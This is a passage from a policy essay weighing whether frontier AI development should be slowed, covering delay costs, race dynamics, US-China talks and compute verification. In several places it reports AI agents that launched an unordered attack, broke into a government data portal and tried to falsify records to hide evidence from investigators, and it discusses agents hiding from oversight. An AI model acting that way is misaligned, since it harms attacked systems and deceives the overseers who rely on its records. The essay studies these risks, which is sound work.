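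He also cited public evidence that AI is advancing quickly. The Center for AI Safety has a benchmark of jobs that take a freelancer about ten hours, and the share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen in a year from under 2 percent to around 40 percent. He claimed that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. He argued that machine learning is a lot like mathematics, so the same could happen there. He raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50 percent in September to about two thirds by November. He sees about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down.

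There are several reasons to be cautious about this. Christiano himself calls the data low-confidence. Mowshowitz notes that anyone would have expected METR's conclusion, because it matches the public trend lines and what employees had been saying. The unpublished data may be excellent, but outsiders can't check it. We also can't tell from a doubling in pace what caused it. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki credits his company's acceleration mostly to investment, whereas recursive self-improvement requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come faster even if the money and the chips stay the same.

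Machine learning is also "messier" than mathematics and depends more on computing power, as Christiano acknowledges in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). A mathematician's proof is finished when it is correct, but a new training method has to be tested on expensive chips. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of which the team spends waiting for experiments to run. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take 40 days. Finishing two and a half times as fast would be a large speedup, but the project couldn't get any faster unless AI also found ways to learn as much from fewer experiments.

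AI is probably speeding up AI research to some extent, but the public evidence doesn't show that a runaway loop has started. The second premise doesn't depend on one, because steady progress at the present rate is enough to cause trouble if a company takes 68 days to notice what its agents are doing.

### Premise 3: safety work needs calendar time, and people would use extra time well

Carlsmith starts from an argument he considers obvious. At each stage of AI development, developers need to do some amount of safety work before they can reach the next stage without disaster. That work takes time, and if they don't have enough, they fail. Having AI systems do the research helps a great deal, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but even those systems need some time.

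Suppose the next dangerous generation of models is 12 months away, and the safeguards for it will take 18 months. If companies slow their progress by a third, the models arrive in 18 months and the safeguards are ready. If the safeguards would take only nine months, the slowdown adds nothing to safety. The premise therefore depends on the second one, because extra time is needed only if the safeguards would take longer than the models.

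The Hugging Face investigation is a small real example of work that needed time even with plenty of AI help. OpenAI and the investigators planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. The investigators discovered only on the second-to-last of their six days how far the agents had gone in trying to falsify their records. They used about $400,000 worth of computing on AI assistance, so they weren't short of machine labour. They needed time to notice that their data was incomplete, ask for more, and check what the AI assistants had told them.

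Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. His view depends on how productive that research would be, which no one can reliably measure. He also thinks people outside the companies need time to decide how they want AI used.

The strongest reason to doubt all this is Amodei's own objection to a pause in 2023, that the models were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares trying to study their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Someone could say the same in 2028 about the models of 2026. Newer models can reveal problems that earlier ones didn't. Cotra says, for example, that investigators hadn't seen sophisticated attempts to hide evidence until the agents tried to falsify records. If companies had stopped a year earlier, researchers might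 have spent that year working on the wrong problems.

Amodei replies that today's models can already act in the world, cheat and deceive, so they are an "almost endless gold mine" for research. That seems right for now. OpenAI has a list of bad behaviours from July that it hasn't fully explained, and as Rodriguez points out, researchers could keep studying existing models if companies stopped building stronger ones. Under pacing, researchers would also still get new models, but later.

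But the objection does affect when a delay is most useful. If some of the safety work can't start until a new model exists, the company has to make time for that work after training the model and before letting it do much. Christiano worries that waiting would be hardest then, because someone could steal a very powerful model once it exists, and a company that had paused to be careful would be racing a thief who hadn't. So he wants companies to slow down now and improve their security, which they can do without the newest model.

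Governments could also use the extra time. According to the Korea Times, a slowdown should allow them to build a way to detect secret development, independent tests of dangerous capabilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. Stephen Casper, who recently finished a computer science doctorate at MIT, told Shapira (2026) that people's limited ability to govern AI may hold the field back more than a lack of nearly foolproof technical tools. People who share his view have a reason to want more time even if alignment research makes little progress.

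The least certain part of the premise is that anyone would use the time well. Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their recent pauses to safety work, but they also have products to improve. If an industry-wide slowdown set no rules for how companies used the time, it could easily lead to better chatbots and only slightly better safeguards. Embedded evaluators could at least report whether companies were working mainly on products or on safety.

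### Premise 4: waiting for proof would leave too little time to act

Suppose governments need two years to pass a law, train inspectors and learn to monitor large collections of chips, and suppose conclusive evidence of danger would appear one year before a catastrophe. These figures are invented, but if they are roughly right, a government that waits for the evidence will be ready about a year too late. Starting now would make it ready in time, and if the evidence never arrives, it will have wasted the money it spent on some inspectors and equipment.

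This is why Carlsmith calls for building the brakes early. The ability to stop is valuable as long as there is a realistic chance of needing it, just as a hospital buys a backup generator without predicting a power cut. Some opponents of restraint admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if it restrains AI. Carlsmith says that in those scenarios their position amounts to "our plan is to die".

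That isn't quite fair to opponents, who might think that restraint would fail in those scenarios too, or that it would make other disasters more likely. Carlsmith accepts that some forms of restraint could do more harm than good, and worries that they could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. His argument works best against people who haven't considered the scenarios.

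Another objection is that the premise would justify restraining almost any new technology, since any of them might conceivably cause a disaster and nobody can prove in advance that it won't. By that standard, governments would have had grounds to hold back a great many harmless inventions. The Irish Times says caution is rational when risks are "unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain", but it is easy to imagine an unknown and perhaps huge risk from nearly anything.

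The reply has to come from the first two premises, because the fourth is a reason not to demand certainty but can't replace evidence. There is already evidence about AI that doesn't exist for most technologies, including a large attack that nobody ordered and warnings from many of the people who build it. Societies also don't usually wait for proof of harm when a product could do great damage. Drug companies in most countries have to show that a medicine is reasonably safe before they sell it, and The Irish Times notes that governments also regulate banks and nuclear energy.

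The Hugging Face incident can support either side. A critic of slowing can fairly say it shows that warnings arrive in time. The agents caused little damage, the companies disclosed the attack, and within two months the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, with a series of increasingly serious accidents, governments can respond to each one.

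Cotra thinks the next warning may be less clear. These agents weren't trying hard to hide from people, and she believes they easily could have if they had tried. More capable agents may hide their actions better, and companies might not disclose what they find. Christiano also doubts that anyone assessing the risks would notice in time, because he expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for people to follow, so that they depend on AI systems to check other AI systems. Neither can show that there won't be another clear warning, but relying on one would be rash, given that OpenAI took more than two months to recognise the last.

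### Which conclusion follows from which premises

The three main conclusions need different amounts of support.

| Conclusion | What the premises must establish | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare to slow | A risk of even a few percent (premise 1), and too little time to prepare after proof arrives (premise 4) | Governments won't misuse the power to restrain AI |
| Slow now | All four premises, including a gap in control that already exists and a good use for the time | Delay costs less than it saves, and rivals don't cancel the benefit |
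| Halt | A risk that stays unacceptable even at a slower pace, no adequate fix in sight, and safety research that can progress without newer models | Nearly every capable developer stops, and someone can judge when it is safe to resume |

Preparing to slow down requires the fewest assumptions. Someone who thinks Christiano is far too pessimistic and that the events of July were mainly OpenAI's fault can still support it. They also don't need to believe that an extra year would be productive, because nobody would be delaying anything yet.

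The case for slowing now depends heavily on the third premise. If companies wasted the time, or if the important research had to wait for newer models, a slowdown would postpone the danger without reducing it much. Postponement has some value to people alive today, but that is a much weaker reason to slow down than the one Amodei gives. Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, partly so that they are able to stop later. He avoids part of this problem because he wants them to spend much of the time on security and governance.

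Justifying a halt takes more than showing that the fastest path is dangerous. Suppose the fastest path carries a 50 percent risk and a slower one carries 10 percent. That difference is an excellent reason to slow down, but supporters of a halt also have to show that the remaining 10 percent is too high and that a halt would reduce it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes both, because it doubts that anyone will solve alignment in time at any pace the companies are likely to accept. Someone who expects another two years of research to solve most of the problem has no reason to support a halt.

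## What a slowdown could cost

A slowdown could make AI safer and still be a mistake if it did more harm than good overall. Opponents describe four main drawbacks. The benefits of advanced AI would arrive later. Whoever enforced the limits could gain dangerous power. Hardware and methods might accumulate during a halt and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. And a badly timed attempt might use up public support that safety advocates would need later.

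### The price of a year's delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year out of 8.2 billion. If advanced AI would end all death, delaying it by one year would lead to 62 million more deaths. But if the extra year makes AI less likely to kill everyone, each percentage point off that risk saves 82 million lives in expectation. The delay therefore saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it cuts the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

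That threshold depends heavily on how much good AI would do and on whose lives count.

| Assumptions | Cut in risk that makes up for a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AI would end all death; only living people count | 0.76 percentage points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths; only living people count | 0.076 points |
| Future generations count; AI would end other existential risks of 0.1% a year | 0.1 points |
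| Future generations count; there are no other existential risks | Under 0.0000001 points |

The threshold in the second row is probably even lower, because most people who die in a given year are old and lose fewer years of life than the average person would in an extinction.

The last row comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. A ten-million-year delay would use up about 1 percent of a billion-year future, so he would accept a delay that long to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

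The figure is too low to use in practice, because civilisation faces other dangers while it waits. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent chance each year of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence would remove those dangers, each year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

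Concern for future generations is also a strong reason to avoid a permanent halt. If humanity needs advanced AI to fulfil its potential, a permanent halt would itself be an existential catastrophe, and a 1 percent chance of such a halt would cancel out a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk.

If Paul Christiano's September estimate of a 15 percent risk within three years is right, a year of safety work could easily reduce that risk by three-quarters of a percentage point. Someone who accepts Nora Belrose's estimate of 1 to 2 percent, and hopes AI will end death, would need that year to remove about half the total risk, and could reasonably oppose a slowdown for that reason alone.

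### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. This is consistent with his 2003 view that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of their dying in a catastrophe.

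He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and that with it they would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 years. Launching it now would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

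That number comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, his formula would put the limit at 33 percent. If it prevented a tenth of deaths, the limit would be 10 percent. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but hardly anyone who wants to slow AI down proposes a permanent halt.

Bostrom's next model is more useful because it allows waiting. The risk from AI falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety work advances, while people go on dying of other causes. If *p* is the starting risk, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m₀* and *m₁* the death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

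*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m₀*, at 2.5 percent, which matches an average of 40 years left to live. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, and Bostrom's own figures support Carlsmith's view. A rate of 2.5 percent would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the total implied by the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites. The actual rate is about 0.75 percent, because much of the world's population is young. The table applies Bostrom's formula to both rates.

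| Starting risk | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay at 2.5% deaths a year | Best delay at 0.75% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A tenth | None | 4.8 years |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 10% | Half | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 50% | Half | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest delays in the last column are probably too long, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages. But the lower rate is much more accurate for a delay of a few years, and several of Bostrom's short delays become long when it is used.

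He also finds that people should wait longer if they care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. In his analysis, giving priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

In his most detailed model, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows as they solve the easier problems. The best plan is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

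*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* disputes the second half of Bostrom's plan, which needs companies or governments to show the most restraint when the profit from continuing would be enormous. A system clever enough to speed up safety research would probably speed up capabilities research even more, since progress there is easier to measure. Inspectors would also find it much harder to catch secret work if one person in a garage could do what once took a team of PhDs.

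Bostrom doesn't claim that his paper settles the matter. In his introduction to an online copy, he says he left the analysis of existential risk for future work, which might never get done. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct. Carlsmith calls leaving out future people "a morally glaring omission". He also points out that if the models described people's interests accurately, everyone should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, but hardly anyone is.

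### What a slowdown would postpone

All these sums assume that slowing frontier AI by a year delays its benefits by a year. Rodriguez replies that if companies stopped building more powerful models, people could still use the current ones, which businesses and scientists have barely begun to exploit. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) expects large parts of the economy, especially government and the sectors it subsidises, to adopt AI slowly. New medicines also have to pass clinical trials before they can save many lives.

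These points lower the expected harm from a short slowdown more than from a long one. Hospitals could spend a year learning to use existing AI and lose little. But if a cure depends on a model that nobody is allowed to build, slow trials would not reduce the loss, because they would also start a year later.

The hope for such cures matters even to people who want a slower pace. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research.

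Investors would lose money too, and Bostrom warns that a pause could bring a recession and make people fight harder over what they have. But Yglesias (2026) points out in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the money and workers now devoted to AI "would not otherwise sit idle". A gradual slowdown would leave more time than a sudden halt to move them to other uses.

### Who controls the limits

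A bad government could abuse a regulator's power to stop AI companies from training new models. It could approve its allies' models, block a critic's, or exempt the army. Bostrom thinks a national security exemption could push AI work into military projects that the public can't see and make an AI-assisted coup more likely.

AI companies could also capture the regulator. Few people outside these companies understand frontier models, so the regulator would have to recruit from them and rely on their advice about which safeguards are practical. Established companies could then help write licence conditions that they already meet but newcomers can't.

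*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment (2023)* warns that restrictions meant to make AI safe could leave the most powerful models to groups rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them, and that these groups could become more powerful than any state. It recommends supporting open-source development so that many people have the technology. That would spread the benefits and let outsiders inspect the models, but it would also give the models to anyone who wanted to misuse them, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

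Carlsmith also worries about concentrated power, but much more under international control than under national regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers compete under its rules. An AI regulator could likewise approve models without owning one. He sees no equally neutral body at the international level. Rival governments might have to merge their AI projects, or one country might gain overwhelming military power and impose limits on the rest.

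The danger also depends on what the limits cover. Large training runs need huge data centres, which inspectors can watch without following individual researchers. To be confident that nobody anywhere was working on better methods, governments would have to watch people and their computers much more closely. Carlsmith calls the surveillance this would require "extremely scary". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict research as well as training, so by that standard it is more dangerous than a limit on compute alone.

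Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing their decisions, and making their powers expire unless governments renew them. Amodei's requirement that officials follow a defined procedure has a similar purpose. It is uncertain whether such rules would restrain a determined president, given the reported request for the federal testing centre's staff to answer informally to the White House.

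Unrestrained development can concentrate power as well. A company that built superintelligence first might dominate its rivals without a regulator's help. A slowdown would give legislatures and courts time to prepare for that. It could make concentrated power less likely if a national regulator ran it, but more likely if a single world project did.

### A jump when the halt ends

During a halt to large training runs, factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep finding ways to train models with less compute. This unused potential is called an overhang. When the halt ended, companies could use the new chips and methods all at once. The next model might then be far more capable than the last, and people would have had no intermediate models to learn from.

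Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, better methods would make each chip eight times as useful after a two-year halt. If companies also doubled their number of chips, the first new model could use 16 times as much effective compute as one trained at the start of the halt. The researchers give a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the gain from methods alone could be between about 3 and 28 times.

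A short delay creates hardly any overhang. Over Anthropic's six-week delay, methods would improve by about 13 percent on the central estimate, much less than the typical gain from one model generation to the next. The problem becomes serious when a halt is long, covers training but not chips or research, and ends all at once. In Bostrom's extreme case, the halt lasts until ordinary home computers can run dangerous models, at which point nobody can enforce it.

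A large overhang could also make the pause harder to end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that people would foresee the jump, hesitate to allow it, and extend the pause, which would make the next jump larger.

The effect would probably often be smaller than these sums suggest. Researchers need big experiments to find better methods, so halting those experiments would slow their work. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for new models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes an industry short of compute by the second quarter of that year. That shortage makes a big unused stock of chips less likely at the start of a halt, though one could build up later.

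A jump would also mostly return AI to where it would have been without the halt. Suppose companies would have reached some dangerous level in 2030, but they stop for two years and then catch up in a single step. They still reach that level no earlier than 2030, and safety researchers have had two years to work. But people lose the experience of living with the models in between. Whether the halt was worthwhile depends on whether people learned more from two years of research on the old models than they would have from the intermediate ones.

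Governments can reduce an overhang by raising a limit in stages, so that developers still build the intermediate models. Pacing avoids most of the overhang for the same reason. Restricting chip production and research would also reduce it, but would require the intrusive monitoring that makes concentrated power more likely.

### Slowing too early or badly

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could fail politically. If governments impose one before AI is very dangerous, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If campaigners demand a pause but are ignored, and no disaster follows, they may lose credibility. A poorly written law could burden companies with paperwork without making their models safer. Carlsmith also fears that a clumsy attempt would polarise the issue.

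Cowen (2023) doubts that slower development would be safer. *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, his reply to calls for a pause, predicted that a slowdown would achieve very little while making AI a political issue, harming American security, and driving talented people away from some of the country's most innovative companies. He asked what proof would allow work to resume, and thought politicians might extend the delay indefinitely. If he is right, AI could arrive later, from less capable developers and under worse rules, without being any safer.

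In a 2026 column for The Free Press, Cowen said that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI's advance. If he is right, attempting a slowdown would have no safety benefit but would still have political downsides.

Cowen's question about proof exposes a weakness in any moratorium without a clear condition for ending it. His prediction about politics is a less persuasive argument against slowing, because AI became a bitter political issue by 2026 even without a government pause. The failed 2023 call for a six-month pause doesn't seem to have used up public support, though a pause that visibly deprived people of jobs or medicines might have.

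In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts part of Cowen's complaint. He rejects both shutting everything down and racing ahead, and proposes a crash programme of alignment research modelled on the American Covid vaccine effort. Such a programme would have few of the drawbacks of a halt, but it could still fail to finish in time, which is the problem a slowdown is supposed to solve.

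*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* suggests starting a gradual slowdown as soon as possible and continuing until superintelligence arrives. That way, nobody has to identify the last safe moment to stop or decide when to resume. But a ten-year slowdown delays benefits every year, including years when the extra safety is small.

### How the costs depend on length and form

| Cost | Effect of a longer slowdown | What makes it worse | What reduces it |
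|---|---|---|---|
| Later benefits | More deaths and lost opportunities each year | Restricting useful applications of current AI | Restricting only more powerful models |
| Concentrated power | Officials have longer to entrench themselves | One project or country controlling AI worldwide | A national regulator that builds no AI, with powers that expire |
| Overhang | The possible jump grows | A full halt that ends suddenly | Pacing, or limits that rise in stages |
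| Lost support | People become less patient if they see no benefit | No clear reason for starting or condition for ending | Preparing first and responding to test results |

Continuing at full speed carries similar risks. A catastrophe would wipe out AI's benefits and kill the people who would have received them. Recursive self-improvement could produce a jump in capabilities at least as sudden as one caused by an overhang. A serious accident could also frighten a government into imposing a much harsher ban than it would have designed calmly.

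The harms of a slowdown are easiest to accept if it is short and limited. If Anthropic's six-week delay postponed the end of all death by the full six weeks, about 7 million more people would die, and a cut of 0.09 percentage points in the risk of extinction would make up for those deaths. If rivals kept going, the delay would do much less harm but also add much less safety. A worldwide halt lasting decades could add far more safety, but it would also postpone any cures for a generation, build up the largest overhang, and need an enforcement system that governments might never give up.

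## Whether a slowdown could be made to hold

A slowdown will hold only if the developers who could break it expect to do better by keeping to it. That depends on how dangerous each thinks a race would be and how well each can see what the others are doing.

### When it pays to race

Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. One of them thinks there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it rushes and builds it first, and a 60 percent chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, it puts the chance at 10 percent. To compare its options, suppose it assigns a value of 100 to a future it leads, 40 to one its rival leads, 70 to a shared one, and zero to extinction. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

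The table shows this country's expected results, and the rival's are the mirror image. The values are invented, and so are the risks in the last column. The risk is 10 percent if this country wins the race, 20 percent if its rival wins, and 2 percent if neither rushes.

| What the two countries do | Result with Carlsmith's risks | Result with low risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 63 | 69 |
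| The country races alone | 50 | 90 |
| Both race | 33 | 61 |
| The rival races alone | 16 | 32 |

With Carlsmith's risk figures, the country does best by copying its rival. Holding back is worth 63 and racing 50 if the rival holds back, but racing is worth 33 and holding back 16 if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will turn up.

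With the low risks, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which many people assume is the only way to think about AI races. If the other numbers in the first column stay the same, a country prefers racing alone when it puts the risk of doing so below 37 percent.

Verification helps in both cases, but much less of it is needed in the stag hunt. There, a country should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly racing is below about 43 percent, so inspectors only have to keep its suspicion below that level. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to cheat even if it trusts the other. With these numbers, inspectors would have to catch cheating about three-quarters of the time, and early enough for the other side to rejoin the race on equal terms.

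A higher estimate of the risk could even make a treaty unnecessary. If two rushed projects together meant an 80 percent chance of extinction, racing a rival that was also racing would be worth 14, less than the 16 from letting it win, so both countries would hold back. But both have to believe the estimate. A government that thinks the danger is a hoax, as Trump says he does, will race whatever the other government believes.

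Carlsmith also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, a country that keeps saying its rival is bound to cheat gives that rival a good reason to race.

### One company alone

A company that is three months ahead can spend three months on safety and still finish first. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The company can't spend longer than its lead, though, and in a close race the lead may be only a few weeks.

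The careful company's other choice is to keep going slowly and fall behind. It avoids causing a disaster itself, and its staff can do safety research that everyone can use. But the developers who remain at the frontier are the ones who cared least about stopping, and the careful company loses customers, investors and perhaps its best researchers to them. Anthropic may not lose much from its six-week delay. A year's delay that no rival joined would probably end its influence over how others build AI, which was its main reason for competing.

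### Companies together

An agreement among all the frontier companies would solve much of this problem, but it might be illegal. The main American competition law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less. Good intentions are a poor defence, as a society of professional engineers found in 1978. It told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public because cheap engineering could be dangerous. The court ruled against the society and refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety.

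Shared safety standards are much less risky legally than a joint promise to train models more slowly. Amodei wants government help with the riskier kinds of coordination, and Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allows. Even if the companies' legal fears are exaggerated, cautious lawyers could stop them from discussing coordination at all.

Companies can lawfully lobby together for a speed limit, and if Congress imposes one, they don't need an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from competition law. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a customer or a foreign regulator could still sue. OpenAI's proposal for limits agreed between labs seems more exposed to challenges under competition law than Amodei's proposal for a law. A law would also bind a company that refused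 to join an agreement. The White House accord is voluntary, and it sets deadlines for safety controls but doesn't limit speed.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about regulation inside a single country. A company could show a regulator its secrets in confidence, because the regulator isn't building a rival model. Some companies might carry on illegally, but he expects serious enforcement to deter most people, and governments already restrict research into chemical and biological weapons.

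### The argument about China

A national law applies only within that country's borders. Earlier in 2026, Amodei argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he couldn't see how to persuade them to stop. By September he wanted democracies to try anyway.

The worry is that an authoritarian government with the best AI could gain lasting military and economic dominance. Democracies could lose their lead by regulating only themselves, by signing a treaty that gives others time to catch up, or by sharing secrets so that an international body can judge whether a model is safe. Carlsmith thinks people who write about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off.

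Much of America's lead is in chips. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies have a substantial advantage in compute and should not squander it. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports the paper's estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will supply 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese labs are still close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes to smuggled chips, computers rented in other countries, and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

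Washington has tried to protect the lead with export controls. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. It now allows licensed sales of the H200, a better chip. On 16 November 2026 it also moved to restrict access to rented computers. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says the new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States.

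Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic isn't a neutral witness, since it would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but there is little doubt that those competitors need chips.

How much a slowdown would help China depends on what kind it is. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and a law slows them by a third, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead would be gone in 27 months. In practice it would probably last longer, because Chinese labs that learn from American models would have less to learn from. Milder rules would have a much smaller effect. According to a guess in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, adding outside audits and location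 checks for chips to the current bills would cost perhaps another 1 percent.

People also use the China argument against rules that have little to do with frontier AI. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes companies and national security officials invoking the race to resist competition and privacy laws. This is a reason to ask whether a particular rule would slow American developers, but it doesn't show that slowing them would be harmless.

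Most supporters of a pause want it to be mutual, and even PauseAI asks mainly for a treaty that China would also have to sign. If both governments could verify such a treaty, neither would be handing power to the other, and both would face a lower risk of catastrophe. Without a treaty, the United States could still use its lead in compute. It could devote only as much compute to new capabilities as China can, and use the rest for safety. That would work only if American companies could stop China from stealing their models, and their security isn't good enough yet.

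A mutual freeze would still be hard to negotiate, because it favours whoever is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Beijing would therefore probably want something in return for staying second, most obviously better chips.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

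Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China formally set up their AI dialogue and promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both governments promised to exchange views again in November.

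Neither statement defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether an incident means a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. These questions are urgent because OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government data portal. If similar agents entered a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack.

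The technology policy specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Technical staff would have to run the channel between them. A system like this wouldn't slow anyone down, but governments would need some of the same reporting rules and contacts to enforce a limit on training.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement isn't in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither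 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement resembles the one Xi made with President Biden in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

Xi also called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is at least compatible with a limit on superintelligence. But Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" on the same trip. The dispute over chips remained unresolved, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

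The talks have so far produced no limit on how capable an AI system may become. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He is probably right about the next few months. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but the public agenda includes nothing like a limit on training.

### Why chips are easier to watch than research

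Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced ones and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The chips go into data centres that cost billions of dollars and use enormous amounts of electricity, so the data centres are hard to hide from satellites or power companies. A few governments working together could track most new chips from the factory to the building where they end up.

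A better training method, by contrast, can be sent in an email. A small team can develop one without a new building, although it needs computers for its experiments. Carlsmith points out that the United States might be confident that China wasn't building new data centres and still not know whether a secret government team was improving its training methods on chips that inspectors had missed.

Those missing chips become more useful every year. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a cheat with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years. This assumes that the cheat starts with the leader's methods and keeps improving them at the usual pace, despite having fewer chips for experiments.

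### Ways to check compliance

Carlsmith discusses several ways to enforce a limit on compute, some of them from work by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Each has an obvious gap, so they work best in combination.

| Method | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and inspections | Inspectors visit declared data centres and compare records with equipment | They may miss undeclared sites, and a government can expel them |
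| Location checks | A chip proves roughly where it is, which makes smuggling harder | Its location doesn't reveal what it is computing |
| Approved connections | Chips refuse to join a cluster big enough for a forbidden training run | Older chips lack the feature, and owners may tamper with new ones |
| Certified training records | The hardware produces a record of the training it has done | Each country has to trust hardware that its rival may have designed |
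| Threat of attack | Countries sabotage or bomb a dangerous project | Defences may improve, and an attack could start a war |

A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted computer sends a message to the chip and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the computer is near Singapore, a chip that is supposed to be there couldn't pass the test from Beijing.

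Developers could also try to hide a large training run by spreading it across many small sites. Slow connections between the sites would make training less efficient, so the run would need more chips. This makes tracking chips more important than only searching for large buildings.

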